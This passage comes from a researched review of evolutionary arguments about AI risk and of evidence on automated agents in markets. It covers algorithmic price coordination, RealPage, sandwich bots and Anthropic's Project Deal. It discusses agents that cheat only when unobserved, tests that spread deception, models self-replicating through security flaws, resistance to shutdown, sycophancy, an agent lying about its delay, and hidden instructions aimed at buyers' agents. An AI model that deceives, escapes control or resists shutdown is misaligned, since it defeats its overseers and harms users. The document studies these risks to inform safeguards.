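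### Whether agents vary and pass on their traits

Hendrycks argues that AI agents will vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a less responsible one might tell its agent not to get caught. Traits can persist without biological reproduction because developers reuse designs and training data, and agents can imitate earlier agents.

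In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but consider them too weak to support the conclusion. They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest biological cases, small undirected changes pass from parents to offspring, whereas AI developers make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from competitors. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection has less influence as lineages mix in this way.

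Borrowing traits across lineages makes descent harder to trace, but a harmful trait can still spread. In simulations by Willis and colleagues, users copied strategies from strangers, and selfish strategies spread.

A better reason for doubt is that a designer can remove a trait before copying an agent. In the example above, correcting one in six of the cheaters' copies would stop cheating from spreading.

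Design could also have the opposite effect if AI systems designed their own successors. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models this case by replacing random mutation with directed design. Boudry and Friederich expect such systems to plan their own development, which would make the process no more blind than breeding. But this should do little to reassure people, because the plans would follow the preferences of whichever systems had already multiplied.

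### Who decides which agents multiply

The best-known objection is that AI systems are domesticated. Biologists usually call a species domesticated if people control its reproduction, and Boudry and Friederich apply the same test to AI. For example, GPT-5 exists because people decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 competed with other models in the wild and reproduced.

Breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient dogs, because breeders kill aggressive animals or stop them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of natural selection. He shows that AI will undergo selection in a broad sense that includes breeding, then predicts selfishness, which is typical only of blind selection.

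This criticism is sound, because Lewontin's conditions do not specify which traits will spread. But, as Boudry and Friederich stress, it does not show that AI will be safe. People have also bred vicious fighting dogs, and an army that selected the most lethal AI systems would be domesticating them too.

Müller and colleagues distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), equates the first with domestication and the second with going feral, and classes the evolutionary methods used in current AI development as domesticated. He condensed the argument into a letter, *Domesticated, Not Feral*, to the journal that published *Evolvable AI*.

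In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered that breeding can go wrong too. Breeders of complex AI systems can judge them only by their behaviour, and tests easily miss rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses, for example, has a 90 percent chance of not appearing in 1,000 tests.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), responded that breeders worked this way for millennia, choosing dogs by their visible traits without understanding genetics. That is true, but because of their ignorance, breeders often ended up with potatoes that had turned poisonous, as Boudry and Friederich mention.

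Müller and colleagues also argue that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026), a summary of their paper by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that developers select AI systems for intelligence, which may make the systems better at deceiving people. Breeders of farm animals, by contrast, selected for traits that did not affect human control, such as yield.

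Suppose a population of 10,000 agents includes 100 that cheat openly and 100 that cheat only when nobody is watching. If a test removes 99 percent of the open cheaters and half of the covert ones, 1 open and 50 covert cheaters remain. The test has strongly favoured concealment, but it has also cut the total number of cheaters by about three quarters. Because the test removes half of the covert cheaters, covert cheating spreads only if it more than doubles the number of copies an agent leaves.

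A test can do worse than this if the agents that pass it are the harmful ones. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models populations in which each belief has a test score and a true value, which is its actual impact. In the model, repeated alignment testing can spread deceptive beliefs until every member of the population holds them.

Boudry and Friederich consider arguments from deception partly circular, because an AI system that hides its selfish aims from its selectors must already have selfish aims. They add that selfishness could build up gradually only if designers failed to respond over many generations. The circularity objection applies to systems that scheme, but not to Eicher's model or to resistant bacteria, where the variants that pass the test spread without planning anything.

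In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry also argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future propagation does not depend on deception. This fairly describes a model in a single conversation. But El and Zou trained their models on the sales pitches that customers preferred, so the wording that persuaded them did propagate. The same can happen to prompts and strategies whenever their owners keep the profitable ones.

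Charles Darwin described "unconscious selection", a process between deliberate breeding and natural selection in which people favour certain animals without meaning to change the breed. A company that shuts down its least profitable AI agents and copies the others may be selecting among them in the same way.

### Selection on a trait that nobody priced

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) tested such a process on 20 agents. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936).

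Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The researchers then applied one of two rules:

- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and the length of the answer did not matter.
- In the token market, each token that an agent wrote (a word or part of a word) cost 1 unit, and a wrong answer cost nothing.

An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. To replace it, the simulation picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and Claude rewrote the survivor's prompt for the new agent, told only to vary it. The agents never learned the payment rule, saw their results or remembered earlier rounds, and the model that rewrote the prompts did not know the rule either, so no agent could have worked out a strategy for the market.

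The researchers ran each market, and a neutral control without selection, ten times. The table gives averages for the first and last rounds.

| | Correct answers | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Neither change in the neutral control was statistically significant. If rewriting alone does improve the prompts somewhat, selection in the token market must also have outweighed that effect, since its agents ended with 10 percent of answers correct, compared with 67 percent in the control. The accuracy market ended significantly above the control in accuracy but not in answer length, so selection may have contributed little to its longer answers.

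The payment rules explain the pressure on the agents. In the accuracy market, an agent that answers a share a of questions correctly earns 100 − 500(1 − a) units per round on average, so it needs 80 percent accuracy to break even. At the initial 37 percent, it loses 215 units per round and goes bankrupt in about the fifth round. In the token market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer. The average agent still wrote 160 tokens in the last round and lost 60 units, so it was still under pressure to write shorter answers.

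Accuracy had no price in the token market, but it fell because models multiply large numbers more reliably when they write out the steps. Accuracy and length had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, and 0.78 in the neutral control alone. Biologists call these correlated traits, meaning that selection on one also changes the other. In the Price equation, the covariance between accuracy and the number of copies was negative because the cheapest agents were usually wrong.

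The surviving prompts reflect this. Agents in the accuracy market inherited instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", while those in the token market inherited "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

The experiment shows that a simple market rule can fill a population with nearly useless agents even though no agent seeks an advantage and nobody wants the result. It also weakens the domestication objection, because accuracy collapsed while the researchers controlled every step of reproduction. Controlling which agents reproduce is therefore not enough unless the breeder also measures what matters.

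But the experiment did not test whether agents come to exploit one another. The agents never traded, talked or competed for the same customer. They affected one another only through the choice of which prompts to copy. The token market also had no customers who could refuse to pay for a wrong sum, so the result applies most directly to work that buyers cannot or do not check. It comes from one model and one kind of task, and the researchers had adjusted some settings in a pilot.

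They suggest a market that prices both traits as a next step. The averages in the table give a rough idea of what might happen. Suppose an agent pays 1 unit per token and a fine of 500 for every error that a customer detects. If customers check every answer, a careful agent from the accuracy market pays about 473 per round and a terse one from the token market pays 610, so careful agents should spread. If customers check only half the answers, the costs are 458 and 385, and terse agents have the advantage. The costs are equal when customers check about two thirds of the answers.

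### Whether exploitation pays

Hendrycks expects exploitative agents to succeed because an agent with weaker constraints has more options. An agent whose only rule is not to get caught can do everything a law-abiding agent does and also break the law when that is profitable. Large enough penalties can remove this advantage, as they can for collusion.

Competition can even make products safer. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, who care about safety. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures, and the costly settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, under strict regulation.

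Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI's inner workings are harder to understand than a reactor's, and that AI has far more uses, so regulators cannot list all the ways it might fail. For exploitation, it matters at least as much that the harm can go unnoticed. People hear about plane crashes, but a buyer may never discover that a product description was false or an expensive treatment unnecessary. Airlines' safety record is therefore a better guide to accidents than to hidden fraud.

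*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich about domination but expects a different harm. On its view, people select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive and sycophantic. Sycophantic AI can confirm users' unhealthy beliefs, and the paper cites cases in which chatbot users became psychotic or took their own lives. Hendrycks notes that a product can gain users by being useful or by only appearing useful. An agent that flatters its users may therefore spread at their expense without trying to control them.

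The philosophers Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao (2026) state their position in the title of their paper, *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*. The token market is a good example of harm that evolves without selfish motives, although its agents resembled Hendrycks's selfish agents in one respect, since they took full payment for worthless answers. Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "selfish". Hendrycks counts such behaviour as selfish even if no motive lies behind it. Boudry and Friederich warn that this usage is so broad that it also makes a cocker spaniel's genes selfish for producing floppy ears that people like.

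### When agents can read one another's code

An agent that visibly cannot cheat may get offers that others withhold from a more flexible agent, so having more options is not always an advantage. This can happen in an open-source game, where each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting.

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players can each submit a program that reads the other's code and cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Each player then earns 3. A player who switches to any other program earns at most 1, because the other player's program then defects. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of moves. If the programs could not read each other's code, mutual defection would be the only Nash equilibrium.

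*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* first checked whether language models can read such programs. The models had to predict whether each of 239 human-written strategies would keep cooperating for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones. Strategies that involve chance were harder to predict.

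In the contest, agents running on Kimi K2 wrote programs for ten successive matches and could study the opponent's previous program before each match. Some agents were instructed to maximise their payoff without deception or exploitation, some to deceive when it helped, and some only to maximise their payoff. They played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a player gains 1 point for collecting a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the opponent collects one.

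The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints, but over ten runs they did not do substantially better than their opponents in either game. The cooperative agents relied heavily on countermeasures, so they were not easy to exploit.

A strategy can earn as much as every opponent it meets and still fail to spread through a population. Suppose every attempt at deception ends in mutual defection, which earns the deceiver and its opponent 1 each per round, while two cooperators earn 3 each. If a share x of the population cooperates, cooperators earn 1 + 2x on average and deceivers earn 1, so payoff-biased imitation favours the cooperators.

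The study also ran an evolutionary contest that began with all three types, and the agents converged to approximate program equilibria. Convergence does not necessarily mean cooperation, because two programs that always defect also form a program equilibrium. The study concludes that open-source games are a workable setting for encouraging cooperation. Because the deceptive agents were instructed to deceive, the contest can test whether selection favours deception but not how often deception would arise unprompted. The agents also have far more information about each other than a buyer has about a seller whose code is secret.

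### Agents that copy themselves

Both sides agree that AI systems reproducing without human control would be a grave danger. Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for that case, since agents that competed for computing power and survival over many generations might resist being switched off. Such agents would not have to be highly intelligent. The summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far more complex than itself. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), in which Boudry restates his case, likewise calls human-level intelligence a somewhat arbitrary threshold for the debate.

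The sides disagree about how near this is. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without being explicitly prompted to, and others in which models copied themselves to new machines by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that this replication is not yet a consequence of evolution. Selection cannot act on identical copies of a program until they start to differ.

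Müller and colleagues want regulation now, because waiting for certainty could mean acting only after a catastrophe. Boudry objects that excessive caution also leads to deaths, as he thinks it did with nuclear power, and that parasites almost never kill off their hosts. The well-mixed Stringmol populations are an exception, because parasites quickly drove everything in them to extinction. Despite his objections, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

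Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators check a whole system, including the software around the model, for five properties:

- it can create new instances of itself;
- its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions;
- it can vary them, for example by rewriting or fine-tuning;
- something selects among the variants, such as profit, user engagement or benchmark scores;
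- it has access to an environment such as the internet or cloud computing.

They also want developers to record the ancestry of prompts, memories and model versions, and not to release any system that can acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Such records would cover cases that a ban on self-replication would miss. For example, a company that automatically retires unprofitable agents and rewrites the prompts of profitable ones has inheritance, variation and selection, even if none of its agents can copy itself.

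## Automated agents in real markets

Automated agents already set prices, trade and gather data in real markets, but most that researchers have studied are not LLM agents. The best field evidence concerns collusion between pricing programs, some of which set prices on their own while others recommend them to a person who decides. There is much less evidence on LLM agents that trade for their owners.

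### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and colleagues, 2024) is the first empirical study of how such software affects competition. Clark and Ershov (2023) explain the method in a shorter article with the same main title. The software's developers say that it learns from past prices, sales and costs, and that most buyers let it set prices without human intervention.

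No public record shows which stations use the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from pricing behaviour. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it reacted to competitors, how closely its prices followed the price of crude oil, and how closely they followed the local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About 20 percent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

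Stations that buy the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. Assad and colleagues therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a proxy for support from the brand's headquarters. Such support makes a station more likely to adopt but should not depend on conditions at that station. Using this proxy, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent. The estimate would be too high if headquarters introduced other profitable changes at the same time.

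Higher margins alone do not prove collusion, because the software may raise them by predicting demand better. But better prediction should also help stations without a local competitor, and their margins did not rise. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. The increase was then almost 40 percent, which would add about 3 cents to a margin of 8 cents per litre.

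The stations' reactions to one another are also consistent with collusion. Once all stations in a market had adopted, each became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, while its response to price increases did not change. Fast reactions make undercutting less profitable. In the earlier example with profits of 15, 10 and 6, halving the competitor's reaction time lowers the discount factor needed for a stable high price from about 0.56 to (5/9)², or about 0.31.

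The petrol market most clearly meets the harm test, one of the three tests of a degenerate equilibrium, because drivers pay for the stations' higher margins. The outcome also seems unintended, although the developers reveal little about their software. If competing stations use the same program, its maker could be coordinating their prices, and Assad and colleagues could not observe which program each station had bought. Immediate matching suggests that the high prices sustain themselves, but nobody has forced a station to cut its price and then followed the market's recovery, as researchers can do in a simulation.

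### Rent recommendations in the United States

The software company RealPage gives landlords daily rent recommendations. People can reject these recommendations, so this is a case of people using software rather than agents acting alone. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimates that landlords use a RealPage algorithm for nearly one in four rentals in apartment buildings.

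Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, studied rents in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019 to separate two effects of pricing software. The software can help a landlord respond to the market, and it can recommend the rents that earn its users the most as a group.

In a recession, a landlord who responds quickly lowers the rent and fills more apartments, whereas coordinating landlords keep rents up and accept more vacancies. Between 2008 and 2010, landlords who used the software charged less and had fewer vacancies than comparable landlords who didn't. In the recovery from 2014 to 2016, they charged more and had more vacancies. The software therefore made rents more responsive, which benefited tenants during the recession.

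The evidence for coordination comes from comparing neighbourhoods. Where more landlords used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had more vacancies. More responsive pricing alone cannot explain this, because it should move rents and occupancy in the same direction. But changes in landlords' costs could explain it, so Calder-Wang and Kim also modelled how tenants choose apartments to test whether rents fitted landlords maximising their own profit or their joint profit.

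A model in which landlords maximize joint profit fitted better among users of the same program, whether RealPage's own or its main competitor, LRO. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant evidence of coordination between users of one program and users of the other. RealPage bought LRO in December 2017, and its customers then included more than 95 percent of the landlords that used such software. The test for coordination among the merged company's customers was inconclusive, perhaps because RealPage had not yet combined the two systems.

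Estimates of the cost to tenants vary widely. The paper by Calder-Wang and Kim puts the extra markup at $25 per apartment per month in 2019, while their slides (2026) give $53. NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs* reports a White House economists' estimate of $70 per month, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023. That estimate covers only the effect of coordination, so it does not subtract any benefit from more responsive rents.

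The effect on tenants meets the test of harm. It is also more than a transfer, because some apartments that tenants would have rented at a competitive price stay empty. But the outcome may fail the test of being unintended. Tenants who sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords alleged a conspiracy to inflate rents. If they were right, this was a cartel organised through software, which is illegal because someone planned it. If the program merely learned that high rents were profitable, the case would be much closer to a degenerate equilibrium. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the code and do not claim to know how the coordination arose.

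The courts have not resolved the question either. In November 2025, RealPage agreed to a settlement with the US Department of Justice that required it to pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). A judge has since approved it. According to WSOC-TV, the company may no longer use confidential landlord data to help set rents, but North Carolina's own case continues. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal makes their claims moot.

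The tenants' own federal case ended in October 2026, when a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to Strupp's (2026) *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, says that the companies deny wrongdoing and that the court did not decide who was right.

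### Trading bots and web crawlers

Some cryptocurrency bots profit from other people's pending orders. On many blockchains, anyone can see these orders, and traders can pay to have their own processed sooner. A bot that spots a large purchase can buy just before it and sell just after it, which traders call a sandwich attack.

Suppose an automated exchange charges no fees and holds 100 coins and $200,000. It sets its prices so that the number of coins times the number of dollars always equals 20 million. A customer who pays $10,000 raises the exchange's dollars to $210,000, so the exchange keeps 95.24 coins and hands over 4.76. If a bot spends $10,000 first, the bot gets the 4.76 coins and the customer gets only 4.33. The bot then sells its coins back for about $10,950, gaining about $950, and the customer has 9 percent fewer coins than it would have had without the bot.

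Customers can protect themselves by setting a minimum number of coins they will accept. If this customer sets it at 4.7, the bot can spend only about $1,345 before the order fails, and its profit falls to about $136.

Sandwich attacks persist because if one bot stops, another takes the profit. They enrich some traders at others' expense, but this exploitation is deliberate, since the owners wrote their bots to do it. The only unplanned part is the competition between bots, which spend money outbidding one another for a place in the queue. Lee and colleagues hold that trading programs with fixed strategies form a society of the firms that run them, not of agents. The bots are a good example, because people decided both to exploit customers and to outbid other bots.

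Web crawlers, which are programs that download web pages, have caused overuse that nobody seems to have wanted. Willis and colleagues mention that crawlers competing for language model training data from small code-hosting websites sent so many requests that some of the sites went down. The crawlers were not LLM agents, but the companies running them face incentives that resemble those of a shared fishery. A company that slows its crawler gets less data, and the site may still fail because of other companies' crawlers.

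An outage harms the site, its users and the crawlers themselves, so the case meets the tests of being harmful and unintended. It is less clear whether the overload persists, because a site can limit or block crawlers and a single outage may be temporary. To count as an equilibrium, the overload would have to return whenever a site came back online.

### LLM agents that trade for their owners

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which LLM agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee then got an agent with a budget of $100, and the agents posted offers and haggled in the company's chat system. Nobody could intervene once trading began.

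The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total. Employees rated the deals at about 4 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. The agents sometimes lacked basic information, and one bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of the four markets, all agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Because chance decided who got which model, the comparison is a fair test of what a better agent is worth:

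| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Result |
|---|---|
| Deals completed | 2.07 more per person |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Perceived fairness of deals | 4.05 compared with 4.06 |

In the market with real trades, the average employee sold 2.7 items and bought 2.7. At that rate, the price differences would cost someone with Haiku about $14 in a week. The employees did not seem to notice the loss. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about a third of the time.

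This was not a degenerate equilibrium. It lasted only a week, the researchers assigned the weaker agents, and colleagues trading spare belongings had little reason to exploit one another. But losses that nobody notices could last, because the people who bear them have no reason to switch to a better agent.

### Where the simulations' assumptions hold

The worst results in simulations depend on conditions that real markets only partly share. Cooperation failed in large groups of anonymous agents whose users copied whatever earned the most. Fraud was most profitable where buyers could not check quality and dishonest sellers could start again under a new name. The table shows which of these conditions hold in the field cases.

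| | Large anonymous groups | Operators copy what pays | Quality hard to check | Easy to return under a new name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol stations | No | Yes | No | No |
| Rental housing | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Cryptocurrency bots | Yes | Probably | Does not apply | Yes |
| Web crawlers | Often | Unknown | Does not apply | Often |
| Project Deal | No | Not tested | Partly | No |

Large anonymous groups are most common where agents share infrastructure, such as websites and online services, so the risk of overuse that Willis and colleagues describe is most relevant there. Limits on requests counteract this risk by removing the option to use too much. Lee and colleagues suggest similar measures, such as caps and priority queues, for cases where wealthy users' agents take most of the available appointments.

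A petrol station, by contrast, has only a few neighbours, and it can identify each one and look up its prices at any time. Such small groups protect a shared resource, but they also make it easier to keep prices high, since each seller can see who has undercut it. A result about free-riding in groups of 64 is therefore weak evidence about whether two sellers will collude.

The number of agents in a market can also overstate how many independent decisions determine its prices. A city may have hundreds of landlords, but if most follow one company's recommendations, far fewer independent decisions determine the rents. LLM agents could create the same problem if thousands of sellers used the same model, even with separate instructions from each seller.

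Businesses copy profitable practices, but slowly. Calder-Wang and Kim classified all of the 20 largest apartment managers as users of pricing software, but after 14 years of growth the software had reached only about a quarter of the buildings in their data. If companies change their software only every few years, the 2,000 generations of copying that Willis and colleagues simulated could represent a very long time.

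A shop can measure whether a new sales agent raises its profits, but a consumer rarely sees what a different agent would have achieved. Even the employees in Project Deal, who saw their results from all four markets, did not clearly prefer the better model's results. Sellers' agents may therefore improve at exploiting buyers faster than buyers' agents improve at resisting. Consumers' ignorance can also stop harmful habits from spreading, because users who cannot tell which agents do best do not know which to copy.

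Selfish instructions may not benefit the users who give them. Some employees in Project Deal told their agents to bargain hard. Their items sold for about $6 more, but almost all of this difference came from their higher asking prices. Hard bargaining itself had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. In a market like this, users who imitate whatever works for others would have no reason to adopt aggressive instructions. In the simulated public goods game, by contrast, a defector gains in every round.

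Quality is easy to check for petrol, which is nearly the same at every station, but harder for used goods or professional advice. In Project Deal, buyers at least received their goods from colleagues and could complain in person. But the agents did not always describe themselves truthfully. One that was arranging a day out with a dog claimed its reply was late because it had just moved into a new home. Anthropic warns that companies may design offers to catch the attention of buyers' agents, or hide instructions in them that trick an agent into acting against its owner.

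Existing law counteracts some false claims. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave a passenger about discounted fares. A company liable for its agent's statements has a reason to check them. But liability works only if the customer discovers the error and thinks it worth pursuing, which is less likely when each loss is a few dollars. Anthropic states that legal and policy frameworks for agents that transact on people's behalf do not exist yet.

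A petrol station cannot return under a new name, but a cryptocurrency bot easily can, because its owner can create new accounts for free. Online shops fall in between. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires marketplaces to collect identifying information from businesses that sell to consumers, and the US INFORM Consumers Act requires them to verify sellers with many sales. These rules make it harder for a banned company to come back, but they identify the business rather than the agent. A company could therefore keep its name and replace a dishonest agent with another that behaves the same way.

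The last safeguard is that people can reject a recommendation or switch off an agent, which is why critics compare AI to domesticated animals. But landlords who profit from high rents have no reason to reject a recommendation to raise them, and the tenants and drivers who would gain from switching the software off do not control it.

### What has been tried against pricing software

Competition law mostly targets communication between companies. Clark and Ershov point out that a company that buys pricing software on its own breaks no competition law in most countries, even if the programs then learn to keep prices high. RealPage's rent software was easier to challenge because it used data from competing landlords. The Department of Justice (2025) explains in a court filing that the settlement restricts the use of sensitive data both when the software recommends a rent and when RealPage trains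 its models.

Such limits would have little effect at German petrol stations, where the software can use public data. Germany publishes petrol prices so that drivers can find the cheapest station, but the same information lets each program detect a competitor's price cut at once. Hiding prices from the programs without hiding them from drivers would be difficult.

Germany then tried to regulate the timing of price changes. Since 1 April 2026, stations have been allowed to raise prices only once a day, at noon. ZEW's *The 12 O'Clock Fuel Regulation* (2026) compares about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and the two weeks after the change, and reports that petrol margins rose by about 6 cents per litre. The researchers link the increase to more predictable pricing. Prices used to peak seven or eight times a day, with chances to buy cheaply in between, but now they stay high from noon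 until the evening.

The rule may also discourage price cuts. If a station lowers its price in the afternoon and its competitors match the cut, the station cannot raise its price again until the next day. Undercutting is therefore riskier than it was before the rule, while competitors can still retaliate immediately.

The study is too short to be conclusive. Fuel prices were volatile because of the Iran war, and petrol prices had been slow to adjust, so some of the increase might have happened anyway. Still, ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) reported in September that the hoped-for lower prices had not come and that Germany's upper house was discussing whether to abolish the rule.

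Penalties have so far been small compared with the estimated gains. An extra $25 a month on each of 4.2 million apartments comes to $105 million a month. The tenants' settlement covers leases over about 85 months, so landlords would have collected about $8.9 billion if that rate had held throughout. The $360 million settlement is 4 percent of that, which would not deter a landlord who cared only about profit, even if detection were certain. The comparison is rough because the markup and the number of users changed over time, and it leaves out legal costs, other settlements and the landlords' promises to change their practices.

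Clark and Ershov describe several other options. Regulators could take a census of pricing software to find out whether competitors use the same program, or ban particular pricing rules. They could also test programs in simulated markets before allowing their use, and flag any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested that the law could extend liability to the companies that supply the algorithms if evidence of harm grew.

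Pricing rules are easiest to ban when they are written down. An LLM agent may be prompted only to earn a profit, while its tendency to avoid price wars comes from the model. Clark and Ershov's argument that algorithms, unlike people, have their rules in their code therefore describes such agents poorly. Testing suits them better than bans on pricing rules, although an agent that behaves well against one set of simulated competitors may collude with a different set.

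A general ban on pricing software would also hurt tenants, who would lose the lower rents that responsive landlords offered during the recession. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore want regulators to preserve the software's benefits while acting against coordination.

### Proposals for agent economies

Broader proposals address markets in which AI agents deal mainly with one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the possible failures into three types: miscoordination, in which agents fail to work together despite sharing a goal; conflict, in which agents with different goals harm one another; and collusion, in which agents cooperate against the interests of others. The report recommends testing AI systems in groups as well as alone, and developing secure ways for agents to interact.

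Developers can test only a small sample of the possible groups of models. Ten models can form 715 different mixtures in a group of 4 and about 97 billion in a group of 64, even if the prompts stay the same. The sweep that Willis and colleagues propose requires fewer tests, but it mixes strategies from only one model, so it cannot detect a model that does harm only when grouped with different models.

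The same tools support both cooperation and collusion. Discussion helped simulated fishing communities protect their lake, but sellers in simulated auctions used messages to hold out for higher prices. Reputation lets agents avoid cheats, but also lets cartel members identify whoever broke the agreement. A designer therefore has to decide which agents may communicate and about what. Fishing communities need to discuss their catches, while competing sellers rarely need to discuss their prices.

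In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify agent economies by whether people designed them or they arose on their own, and by how easily their effects spread to the human economy. They expect the present course to lead to a large, unplanned agent economy closely tied to the human one, and they argue for deliberate design instead.

Separating agents from the human economy limits both the damage from failures and the benefits. The three copies of Project Deal in which no goods changed hands were almost perfectly separate, so nobody gained or lost anything from the bargains made there. An agent that books a real flight or buys a real bicycle has to affect the human economy, so complete separation suits tests better than everyday use.

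The paper also suggests distributing scarce resources through auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same budget, so that rich users can't simply outbid poor ones. But equal budgets are not enough if some agents negotiate better than others. In Project Deal, everyone started with $100, and those with the weaker model still paid more and received less. An auction with simple rules might reduce this advantage by leaving less room for haggling. A market could also give every user the same model, but that would bring back the problem of many sellers relying on one system.

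Tomašev and colleagues also discuss digital credentials that an agent could use to prove who it acts for or that it has passed a test. These would make it harder to cheat and return under a new name, and could help victims find the person liable. They would also reduce privacy and make it easier for sellers to identify and punish a competitor that cuts its price. As a compromise, the platform could verify every owner but hide their identities from other traders. Banned owners could then not return, and sellers could not use the credentials to identify their competitors.
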